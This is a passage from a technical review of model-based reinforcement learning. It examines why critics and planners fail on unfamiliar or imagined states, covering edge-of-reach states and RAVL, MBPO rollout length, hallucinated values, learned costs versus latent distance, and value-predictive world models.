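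INTACT, a model that also learns to propose actions directly, showed the largest benefit from less search. On Reacher, it succeeded in every episode with 300 sequences but in only 85 per cent with 9,000. The longer search may have moved away from good proposals towards plans that merely scored better, which would be a reason to limit how far a search may go. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they compared success rates without executing the rejected plans. The drop in success is consistent with exploitation, but establishing exploitation would also require showing that the scores kept improving while the real outcomes got worse.

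## States whose value is used but never trained

Training can select a critic's errors, as a planner's search does. Many critics maximise over their own estimates while they learn, so an overestimate that gets selected enters the training targets for other states. In offline learning, this can push the critic's values up without limit, even with a perfect world model.

### How one wrong value spreads

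The temporal-difference target from the first section was $r + \gamma V(z')$. A critic that also takes an action as input needs an action for the next state, and the classic choice is the one it rates highest:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, written $s$ rather than $z$ because most experiments in this section give the agent the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints instead of a latent. In agents with a policy network, the policy picks $a'$, and the result is much the same because training pushes the policy towards highly rated actions.

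The pair $(s', a')$ in the target may be missing from the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this inevitable once the learned policy differs from the one that gathered the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no loss constrains the values of unobserved pairs, so infinitely many critics can satisfy all the equations from an incomplete dataset.

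In an example with three states, A, B and C, the dataset contains a single journey, in which the action "go" leads from A to B, from B to C and from C to the end. The last step earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of "go" is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. At C the agent could also turn left or right, which would end the journey without a reward, but the dataset contains neither action. The critic assigns a value of 5 to left and −5 to right, although both are worth 0.

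Suppose the estimates for "go" all start at 0, and each update replaces them with their targets, calculated from the previous row of the table. The table shows the values of "go" at B and A when the guess for "left" stays at 5, and when it changes whenever the value at B does.

| Update | B, guess fixed | A, guess fixed | Moving guess for "left" at C | B, guess moving | A, guess moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
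| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0 | 10.40 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 16.23 | 9.36 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 22.53 | 14.61 | 8.42 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 29.33 | 20.28 | 13.15 |

With a fixed guess, the error reaches B after one update and A after two, shrinking by the discount factor each time. Both values end up five times too high. They satisfy every equation in the dataset, so the training loss is zero and doesn't reveal the error. The critic's two guesses at C had errors of +5 and −5, which average to zero, but the maximum uses only the +5. If the target had used the recorded action at C, the values would have settled at the correct 0.9 and 0.81.

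A neural network can rarely change its output for one input without changing it for others, so the other columns assume that the guess at C moves 1.2 times as far as the value at B. Refitting a straight line through the origin at one point has the same effect on its value at a point 20% farther out. A higher guess raises the target for B, and the higher value at B raises the guess again. Each rise is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the one before, and after 100 updates the guess reaches about 148,000, though no reward in the chain exceeds 1.

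If the guess moved only half as far as the value at B, it would level off at about 9.1. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) analyses a similar loop in critics for Atari games and finds that replaying a single step inflates the values only up to a finite limit. Whether the values grow without limit therefore depends on how much the untrained values change when the network updates the trained ones.

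### Why rollouts are short

A world model can help with this problem, because it lets an offline agent turn left at C in imagination and find that doing so earns nothing. But full episodes in the usual robot simulators last up to 1,000 steps, and a learned model's errors build up long before that.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which became the standard compromise. The algorithm picks a recorded real state at random, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and stores the imagined steps. Soft actor-critic then trains on the stored steps, with 20 to 40 updates per real step. MBPO replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones, so the agent still practises the late stages of an episode without imagining everything before them.

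Janner and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the real return $\eta[\pi]$ of a policy $\pi$, which simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(k\,\epsilon_{m'} + \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right).$$

Here $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ is the return under the branched rollouts, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the current policy and the one that gathered the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. Longer rollouts shrink the term with $\epsilon_\pi$ and increase the one with $\epsilon_{m'}$. Extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy distance, 11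 steps if it is nine tenths of that distance, and zero if it is larger than the distance.

An earlier form of the bound made a worst-case assumption about how model error grows as the policy changes, and it was tightest when the model was not used. Janner and colleagues then measured this growth and found that error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which gave them a reason to use the model for at least a few steps.

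MBPO did as well on a four-legged robot after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but produced worse policies than short ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. However, MBPO learns online, so new real experience keeps correcting the critic. The bound has no term for the errors of a critic that learns from the rollouts.

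Offline methods adopted the recipe but used a fixed dataset instead of a growing one. The recipe is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends short rollouts from real states and notes that training often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one.

### Endpoints that no rollout leaves

A rollout of $k$ steps visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$. Each step updates the value of the state where it starts, using the value of the state where it ends. The last state, $s_k$, supplies a target but receives no update. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier, because they train its value. But some states are so far from the dataset that rollouts reach them only at the last step, so their values are used as targets but never trained.

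Suppose every rollout in the chain starts at A and lasts two steps, so it goes from A to B to C and stops. No action at C ever receives an update, no matter how many rollouts the agent collects or how accurate the model is.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such states "edge-of-reach". Their definition assumes a deterministic model and start states drawn from the dataset. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability density of being in state $s$ after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$. The state $s$ is edge-of-reach if

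$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \ \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and } t = 1, \dots, k-1.$$

Strictly, the second condition should also cover $t = 0$, because start states receive updates. With a random model, almost any state may have a small chance of appearing early, so Sims and colleagues replace the zero probability with a small threshold.

They also prove that an error of $\epsilon$ at $s_k$ can add as much as $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the error at $s_t$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 95 per cent of the endpoint's error can reach the start. The endpoint's error also changes during training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the endpoint's value drifts, like the moving guess in the table, because it shares parameters with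 the values that training updates.

### Better dynamics, worse policies

Offline model-based methods usually add a penalty to MBPO. MOPO, for example, lowers the imagined reward wherever the learned model is uncertain. The penalty's stated purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting model errors, which implies that a perfect model would need no penalty.

Sims and colleagues tested this by training agents with the true dynamics in place of the learned model and changing nothing else. (Gao and colleagues, in the previous section, made a similar swap, but only in the planner.) With the true dynamics, model uncertainty is zero and the penalties vanish, so all the penalised methods become the same algorithm. The table gives normalised D4RL scores. MOBILE, the strongest penalised method at the time, represents the group, and the last two columns show RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

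| Task | Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah | medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah | medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper | medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
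| Hopper | medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d | medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d | medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Across the nine datasets, the penalised method's average falls from 96.7 with the learned model to 38.5 with the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which fits five of the nine datasets, where the score drops by 84 to 95 per cent. Hopper medium-replay loses about a third, with large differences between runs, and HalfCheetah mostly holds up. (The two HalfCheetah scores of 72.2 also have the same reported spread, which may be a copying slip.)

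Sims and colleagues also tested blends of the learned model's predictions and the true dynamics, in varying proportions, on Walker2d medium-expert. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned the strength of its penalty.

### Values in the billions, rewards below ten

When Sims and colleagues then used a learned model with no penalty, the critic's values on Walker2d medium-expert grew past $10^{10}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward gives a value 100 times its size, so a value of $10^{10}$ would require a reward of $10^8$ at every step.

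Overestimated rewards cannot explain the explosion. The agent's imagined rewards averaged 3.96 per step on this dataset, the same as under the true dynamics, and even an endless stream of them would be worth only 396. Imagined rewards averaged 4.89 on HalfCheetah medium, against 5.01 under the true dynamics, and 2.37 on Hopper medium-replay, against 2.44.

Sims and colleagues tested whether edge-of-reach states can cause this failure in a small environment where the agent moves a point around a plane. The next position is the current position plus the action. Every rollout starts in a square from −2 to 2 on both axes and uses the true dynamics, but stops after 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 training epochs. Between epochs 25 and 160, the policy began to move toward unobserved positions and actions, and it then reached the edge-of-reach states. The values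 then grew without limit, and the final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

When the training was repeated with the correct values inserted at the edge-of-reach states, the agent learned a successful policy, even though the correction affected only 0.4 per cent of the states that came up in training. So the untrained endpoints caused the whole failure in this environment. The same correction can't be applied in practice because it requires knowing the true values in advance.

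### RAVL

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) replaces the penalty on uncertain dynamics with pessimism about values. It trains $N$ critics side by side, and each learns from the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The critics tend to agree where they have had training data, so taking their minimum changes the value little. At an untrained endpoint their estimates vary widely, so the lowest is usually much lower than the average. In the small environment, the critics disagreed far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL learned about as well as the agent with the corrected values. On D4RL, RAVL also used a term that keeps the critics different from one another. It used 10 critics for every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 30.

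RAVL borrows this rule from EDAC, a method without a world model, but in RAVL the rule leaves the policy freer to improve on the data. EDAC trains its critics only on recorded actions, so their estimates differ for any action that departs from the recorded behaviour. RAVL trains its critics on rollouts that include the current policy's actions, so their estimates differ mainly at states whose values the rollouts do not train. On HalfCheetah medium, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

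Over the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 96.0 with the true dynamics and 93.8 with the learned model. Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the diversity term for the true-dynamics runs, so the small gain may come partly from tuning. With learned models on all 12 datasets, including the random ones, RAVL averaged 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0.

The evidence is weaker for agents that imagine in a latent space. On V-D4RL, a set of tasks where the agent sees only images, adding RAVL's critics to an offline version of Dreamer raised the average score from 35.5 to 37.6. Scores rose on six of the eight datasets, with the largest gain on the medium dataset of a walking task (from 34.1 to 48.6), and fell on both replay datasets. Sims and colleagues also kept the usual penalty on model disagreement because it improved performance, so these results, unlike those on D4RL, do not show that value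 pessimism is enough by itself.

### How much this says about model error

The experiment with true dynamics shows that short rollouts without pessimism can ruin the critic even when every prediction is correct, so model error is not the only possible cause of failure. In the terms of the first section, the critic assigns the wrong value to a real but unfamiliar state.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the established penalties work mainly by accidentally suppressing the values of edge-of-reach states. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to rise with distance from the dataset, and edge-of-reach states also lie far from it. But the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's critics was only 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so either quantity accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in the other.

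The reward comparison shows that the model did not predict excessive rewards, but it doesn't test whether the model predicted wrong next states, and the critic may not have been trained on those states either. This probably matters little on D4RL, since RAVL gained only about two points when given perfect dynamics. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks, and that the two problems could occur together in other settings.

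Ni and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent check. Their agent, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and ends a rollout when its learned models disagree too much. Its average D4RL locomotion score was 80.1 with the loosest limit on disagreement they tried, which let many rollouts run for hundreds of steps, and 22.5 with the strictest, which cut rollouts much earlier. Across all their benchmarks, the strictest limit led to scores of 5 or less on 16 datasets, with value estimates far above what the policies earned.

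Cutting rollouts earlier did not help, which suggests that accumulated model error was not the main problem. Ni and colleagues attribute the problem to the untrained endpoint, whose value has less weight in longer rollouts. Their results support this explanation, but they used learned models throughout and did not repeat the test with true dynamics. The size of the effect also depends on the task. On four AntMaze datasets, the strictest rollout limit lowered the average score only from 43.2 to 32.7.

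### Values of states that do not exist

A learned model can end a rollout in a state the agent could never reach, which can't happen with true dynamics. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the damage this can do in Dyna, a family of online agents that train their values on both real and simulated steps. Its "Hallucinated Value Hypothesis" is that an agent learns less well when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated states.

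One example, Borderworld, is a grid with a reward at one goal and a border that the agent can't enter. In most places, the action "west" moves the agent one cell to the left. A neural network that has learned this pattern will probably predict that "west" also moves the agent into the border from the cell beside it. If the critic starts out with high values everywhere, the border cells keep theirs, since no real visit ever lowers them. Simulated steps into the border then raise the value of "west" in the neighbouring cells, and the agent may walk towards the border instead of the goal.

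An agent in a world this simple may eventually correct its model by bumping into the wall. Some simulated rollouts may also lead back out of the border, and an agent that updates every state along a rollout would then train the border cells too. But an agent that adds up the rewards along a growing rollout and updates only the real state at its start would never train those cells.

Aminmansour and colleagues instead run the model backwards. Their predecessor model starts from a real state and predicts which states and actions could have led there. The agent then updates these imagined states towards the value of the real one, so it never uses the value of an imagined state as a target. They report that this agent coped with an imperfect model in Borderworld where the other Dyna variants failed, and that they found the same pattern on three standard benchmarks.

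The right prediction for the backward model depends on how often the agent visits each possible predecessor of a state, so it changes as the policy improves. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the model's training data with a fixed policy.

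## Scoring imagined states with a critic fitted on real ones

Sommer and Schilling trained their critic only on stored latents encoded from recorded images. During planning, the critic scores only imagined latents, the final states of rollouts. With an exact world model, the two kinds of latents would coincide. But a learned model's small errors can add up until its latents match no real observation, and the critic has no training data for such latents. The backward model of Aminmansour and colleagues keeps imagined states out of the critic's training targets, but a planner that compares imagined futures still has to score them.

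### Rewards for images that never occur

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem for rewards in a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the middle of a target earns 20. The shape of the explosion shows how much the hit earned, so a program can learn the rewards by looking for explosions.

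Talvitie's world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. For some pixels of the explosion, the patch is too narrow to include the bullet, so the model predicts a malformed explosion that never occurs in the game. A reward function could assign this image any number and still be correct on every image the game produces. The most useful number for planning is 20, since the bullet did hit the middle, but that answer is specific to this model's flaw.

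To make this precise, suppose the model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. After $t$ steps the environment is in state $s_t$ and the model in state $z_t$. Talvitie proves that the average error in the model's estimate of an action's value over $T$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q - \hat Q\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|,$$

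where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state. The right-hand side compares only rewards, so $z_t$ need not look like $s_t$. An earlier bound charged the largest possible reward for every wrong state, and Talvitie shows that the new bound is at least as tight.

The bound suggests running the model and the environment in parallel and training the reward function to predict the real reward from the model's state. Talvitie compared this with a reward function learned from real images and with a handwritten "perfect" one that checks for the correct explosions. When the patch was large enough for exact predictions, the choice of reward function made little difference. With the narrow patch, planning failed using the perfect function and did poorly using the one learned from real images.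 It did about as well as with a perfect model when the reward function was trained on the model's own images and the dynamics model was trained to recover from its own errors. The ranking was the same in a version where the bullseyes moved in a way the model could not predict.

The perfect function failed because it detected only correctly shaped explosions, and there were none, so the planner missed real rewards. Exploitation is the opposite failure, in which a planner pursues rewards that do not exist. Both can happen because real data do not limit the error on unreal states in either direction, and the same is true of a critic's values.

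### Latent distance in TwoRoom

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the mismatch while fixing a different problem. Singh had trained a copy of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and planned 25 steps ahead, using the standard cross-entropy planner with squared latent distance. The agent reached 94 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of those 100 steps away, with 50 episodes at each distance.

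Poor predictions were an unlikely cause. On recorded clips, the model's error after 25 steps was 9 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and after 75 steps it was 19 per cent. Singh then encoded images of known positions and compared the latent distance between them with the true distance:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
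| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Latent distance increases with actual distance at short range, levels off at about 80 units, and falls slightly after 120 units. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance, and may score better by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started. Singh attributes this to the fall in latent distance, but that fall is less than 4 per cent from the peak, and an agent wandering without guidance could also end up farther away.

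The latents do contain the missing information. A linear map fitted to 350 of them recovered the agent's position on other images to within 1.7 units on average. Singh used this map to build a new cost, the distance between decoded positions. A second replacement cost came from a small neural network that estimates how many frames separate two images from the same recorded episode. This network serves as a critic and needs no position labels. Singh changed only the planner's cost, not the world model. The table shows success on goals 100 steps away for Singh's checkpoint and the one released with LeWorldModel.

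| Planner's cost | Singh's checkpoint | Original authors' checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of frames to the goal | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's checkpoint, the learned cost did best even though it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions did. Singh attributes this to the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the learned cost was 24 per cent higher when the wall lay between them, while squared latent distance was 4 per cent lower. Decoded positions do not account for the wall. This is a plausible reason for the ranking, but the results of 98 and 88 per cent differ by only five episodes, which could be chance.

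### The learned cost on imagined latents

The learned cost did much worse on the original authors' checkpoint because that world model's imagined latents drift farther from the encoder's. Singh had trained the cost only on encoded latents. On pairs of encoded latents, its estimates were off by 10.4 frames on average. When one latent in each pair was imagined, the error rose to 18.0 frames, an increase of 74 per cent. On Singh's own checkpoint, where the world model's one-step error was less than a third as large, the increase was only 3 per cent, so testing on that checkpoint alone would not have revealed the problem.

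Singh's correction resembles Talvitie's. It rolls the world model forward under recorded actions and also trains the network on the resulting latents, with the recorded number of frames as the target. This cut the average error to 7.4 frames on encoded latents and 8.2 on imagined ones. The retrained network was more accurate on imagined latents than the original had been on encoded ones, but the planner reached only 34 per cent of distant goals with it, compared with 70 per cent using the linear cost.

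Singh's explanation is that a neural network still extrapolates badly when latents drift, while a linear map degrades more gracefully. The map from latent to position depends on only two directions in a 192-dimensional space, so drift in the other 190 does not change the predicted position. The choice of training rollouts may also have contributed, though Singh did not test this. The rollouts followed recorded actions, whereas the planner tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps those with the lowest cost. A low average error on recorded behaviour is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the latents that the planner selects.

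These results come from one simple environment, with one training seed per checkpoint. Singh also compared four checkpoints and found that planning with latent distance succeeded more often when that distance ordered positions better. The checkpoints differed in several training settings at once, so the comparison does not show what makes a latent space good for planning. Singh adds that checkpoints with more accurate predictions succeeded less often, but the reported figures do not support this, because the checkpoint with the lowest success rate had a larger one-step error than the one with the second-lowest success rate.

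A learned cost can also be worse than latent distance in a task without walls. In Reacher, the agent must bring a two-jointed arm to a target pose. When Sommer and Schilling gave the cross-entropy planner their critic instead of latent distance, success at the stricter tolerance fell from 80.3 to 63.3 per cent with LeWorldModel and from 80.0 to 56.3 per cent with PLDM. The success rates of two other planners, MPPI and a gradient planner, changed by less than 6 percentage points. The cross-entropy planner's larger drop might mean that its search found more of the critic's errors, but Sommer and Schilling did not check the plans for this. Their learned planner RP1 reached 95.3 per cent with LeWorldModel and the same type of critic, so a critic trained on encoded latents can still guide planning well.

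### Why exact prediction leaves distances open

Better predictions would bring imagined latents closer to encoded ones, but might not make latent distance useful. Suppose a world model encodes the agent's position as two coordinates and predicts every move exactly. The agent is at (0, 0), goal A is at (1, 0) and goal B is at (0, 2). The action "right" adds (0.1, 0) to the agent's position. Goal A is nearer, at a distance of 1, while goal B is at a distance of 2.

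Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 throughout gives a second model, in which the encoder places goal A at (10, 0) and "right" adds (1, 0). Every prediction is still exact, so prediction accuracy doesn't distinguish this model from the first. But goal B is now nearer, at a distance of 2, while goal A is at a distance of 10. If a wall makes the trip to A longer than the trip to B, only the second model ranks the goals correctly.

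Sommer and Schilling's proof of the general result, which the first section mentioned, uses the same idea. Let $E$ be the encoder, $h$ the dynamics network and $s'$ the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, so that an exact model satisfies $h(E(s),a) = E(s')$. For any invertible matrix $A$, define

$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z,a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z,\,a).$$

The new model is exact too:

$$h_A(E_A(s),a) = A\,h(E(s),a) = A\,E(s') = E_A(s').$$

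When the two goals lie in different directions, some $A$ maps those directions to separate axes. Stretching one axis can then make the goal on it farther than the other by any ratio.

Training can remove some of this freedom. LeWorldModel's training loss includes a term that pushes the latents towards a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, which rules out stretching but not every distortion. For example, rotating each latent about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves the bell curve but changes the distances between latents, and the dynamics network can absorb this change as well. In Singh's measurements, the term did not produce a usable distance in TwoRoom.

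Some tasks cannot be captured by any latent distance. If a robot can push a block off a table but can't pick it up again, the trip from "on the table" to "on the floor" is short and the return trip is impossible. A distance is the same in both directions. Sommer and Schilling therefore give their critic a second term that depends on direction:

$$V(z,z_g) = \|u(z)-u(z_g)\| + \max_j \max\big(0,\; v_j(z_g)-v_j(z)\big),$$

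where $u$ and $v$ are outputs of the critic network and $V$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal.

A critic also avoids the stretching problem. If $V$ is correct on the original latents, then $V(A^{-1}z, A^{-1}z_g)$ is correct on the stretched ones, and training on the stretched latents can find this function. Latent distance, however, needs no training data, so it works the same way for any pair of latents, encoded or imagined. A planner that uses a critic loses this uniformity but gains a score that can be trained to account for walls and one-way moves.

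Even with perfect values for real states, a model's average prediction error is a poor guide to how well it supports planning. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six variables matter to the task, and six others describe distractions. The planner scored its predicted states from a table of exact values. Two models had nearly the same average error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first, with almost all of its error on the distractions, succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. The second, with much of its error on the variables that matter, succeeded in 37 per cent.

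The table of values excludes the six distractions by design, so errors in them could not affect the plan. A learned critic takes the whole latent as input, and drift in a direction unrelated to the task can still change its output because the critic was trained only on encoded latents, which don't contain such drift.

### Training the dynamics to predict value

*VPFlow*, whose world model learns to predict value instead of the next latent, is designed for agents that learn from recorded data to reach given goals. Starting from a recorded state, it rolls the dynamics network forward under the recorded actions and minimises

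$$\big(V(\hat z_{t+h}, z_g) - R_{t+h}\big)^2, \qquad R_{t+h} = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat z_{t+h}$ is the latent after $h$ imagined steps, and $d$ is the number of steps the recorded journey took from that point to the goal. The target is the discounted sum of a −1 reward for each of those steps. With 40 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about −33.1. The target uses the recorded step count rather than the critic's own estimates, so errors cannot spread through bootstrapping.

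This loss trains the encoder, dynamics and critic together, and it trains the critic on the kind of input the planner will give it. In tests on a visual task with a robot arm, a drawer, a window and buttons, the imagined latents drifted farther from the encoded latents than in a model trained to match the two, but the critic usually assigned them closer values.

Training the rollouts instead to match encoded latents cut the latent error by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets, but didn't raise success on any of them. Success fell from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on a version of the drawer task without images, and from 79.2 per cent to zero on a visual block-moving task.

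Part of this drop came from a collapsed encoder rather than from the choice between values and states. In the block task, the encoder gave nearly identical latents to all images, which makes the next latent trivial to predict and useless for planning. State-predicting models normally include safeguards against collapse, but the tested version had none. Adding LeWorldModel's safeguard improved the results but did not eliminate the drop.

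The measurements also don't rule out errors in the critic. They come from successful episodes and compare the critic's value for an imagined latent with its value for the encoded one, the difference $V(z_H) - V(e_H)$ in the first section's formula. Both values can be wrong even when this difference is small. The critic's targets reflect how long the recorded journeys took, and some may have taken much longer than necessary.

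Even with value-predictive training, unrestricted search over actions reduced success. Averaged over 30 datasets, the policy alone succeeded in 28.0 per cent of episodes, while a cross-entropy search over actions with the same world model and critic succeeded in 10.0 per cent. *VPFlow* attributes the drop to action sequences unlike the recorded ones, for which the critic's score is unreliable. When the search could only vary the random input to a policy trained to imitate the data, success rose to 40.2 per cent with the cross-entropy method and to 52.1 per cent with the agent's usual search procedure. The critic was trained on imagined latents from rollouts under recorded actions, and its accuracy there evidently does not extend to every action sequence a planner might try.

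Even with the restricted search, success on some datasets peaked and then declined with further rounds, while the imagined score kept rising. The earlier studies of search size lacked such direct evidence of exploitation. *VPFlow* gives no figures for the decline, and its main results largely avoid it because the number of rounds was chosen for each dataset by success rate in the simulator.

Talvitie's bound allows for a world model that predicts the wrong states but the right rewards. *VPFlow* shows that such a model can work at a larger scale when it learns together with the critic. This result does not contradict Singh's, because Singh's cost function was fitted to a world model that had been trained without it.

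### Separating failures of representation, dynamics and decision

A plan may fail because of the encoder or the cost, the dynamics, or how the planner uses its scores. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) test these possibilities one at a time in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. Like Zhang and Li, they score each action sequence on both its imagined final latent and the encoded real outcome. They use 300 sequences from each starting state and cover five world models on Push-T, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube, with squared latent distance as the cost.

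The rank correlation between the cost and the true distance from the goal measures how well the cost ranks outcomes. It is 1 when both give the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. A low correlation on real outcomes suggests a problem in the encoder or the cost. If the correlation is lower still on imagined outcomes, that suggests a problem in the dynamics model.

For LeWorldModel on Reacher, using real outcomes raised the correlation from 0.464 to 0.975, so prediction errors caused nearly all of the loss. On Push-T it rose from 0.193 to 0.631, which suggests faults in both the dynamics and the cost. On Cube it stayed near zero either way, as it did for the other four models. Real outcomes helped little in Zhang and Li's smaller search on Push-T, so how much of the error on that task comes from the dynamics and how much from the cost depends on which plans one compares.

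The Cube result comes from a hard test, because the 300 sequences came from the last round of a cross-entropy search, where the candidates are alike and hard to rank. The encoder can still be useful even if the distance is not. On Cube goals 100 steps away, Sommer and Schilling's critic raised the cross-entropy planner's success with LeWorldModel from 58.0 to 77.7 per cent. Doing nothing succeeded in 45.3 per cent of those episodes, so the critic more than doubled the margin over inaction. The encoded latents must therefore contain information that the distance does not capture.

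To study decisions, Min and colleagues split the prediction error in two. Let $p_j$ be the imagined latent for sequence $j$, $\delta_j$ its difference from the encoded real outcome, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these differences over all $K$ sequences. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|\delta_j\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|\delta_j-\bar\delta\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is a shift that all the action sequences share. The second measures errors in how outcomes differ between sequences. With squared distance, a shared shift changes the difference in cost between sequences $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle \bar\delta,\; p_i - p_j\rangle$. Even a large shift leaves the ranking of the sequences unchanged if it is at right angles to every $p_i - p_j$.

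Min and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and task, covering four of the models, with 256 new starting states per task. The shared shift was the larger part of the error in 14 of them. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between sequences produced a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shift, although it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shift worked better on Push-T and Reacher, so neither correction is always better.

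A learned critic may be more sensitive to the shared shift than latent distance is, because a shift can move all the candidates into a region where the critic has no training data. Its errors there need not follow the formula for squared distance. Min and colleagues did not test learned critics.

Their corrections also require the real outcomes, which a planner doesn't know. To see whether training could achieve something similar, they trained LeWorldModel's dynamics with six objectives, in 72 runs. On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in the differences between sequences by 8.4 per cent compared with ordinary training, but planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5. None of the added objectives they tested in planning clearly improved on ordinary training on any task.

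## Whether live experience corrects the critic

An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can find its critic's errors without an extra training objective. If the critic overrates an action, the agent tends to choose it, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate. The planner's tendency to choose overrated actions then becomes useful, because it leads the agent to where new data would help most.

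This argument applies only to overestimates. Suppose actions A and B are each worth 5, but the critic values A at 8 and B at 3. The agent takes A, and repeated updates lower A's estimate to about 5. The critic still values B at 3, so the agent keeps choosing A and never learns what B is worth unless it explores. The argument also assumes that the agent acts on the same values it is training, and that new data arrive faster than training creates new errors.

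### Learning from another agent's records

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested how much an agent gains from collecting its own data. They used DreamerV3, from the Dreamer family, on 31 tasks: 18 simulated control tasks, eight robot manipulation tasks and five simple video games. They compared three agents on each task:

- The Active agent acts with its current policy for a million steps, stores what happens and learns from it.
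- The Passive agent has the Active agent's complete dataset from the start and adds nothing to it.
- The Tandem agent trains on exactly the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order. Only the random starting weights of its networks differ.

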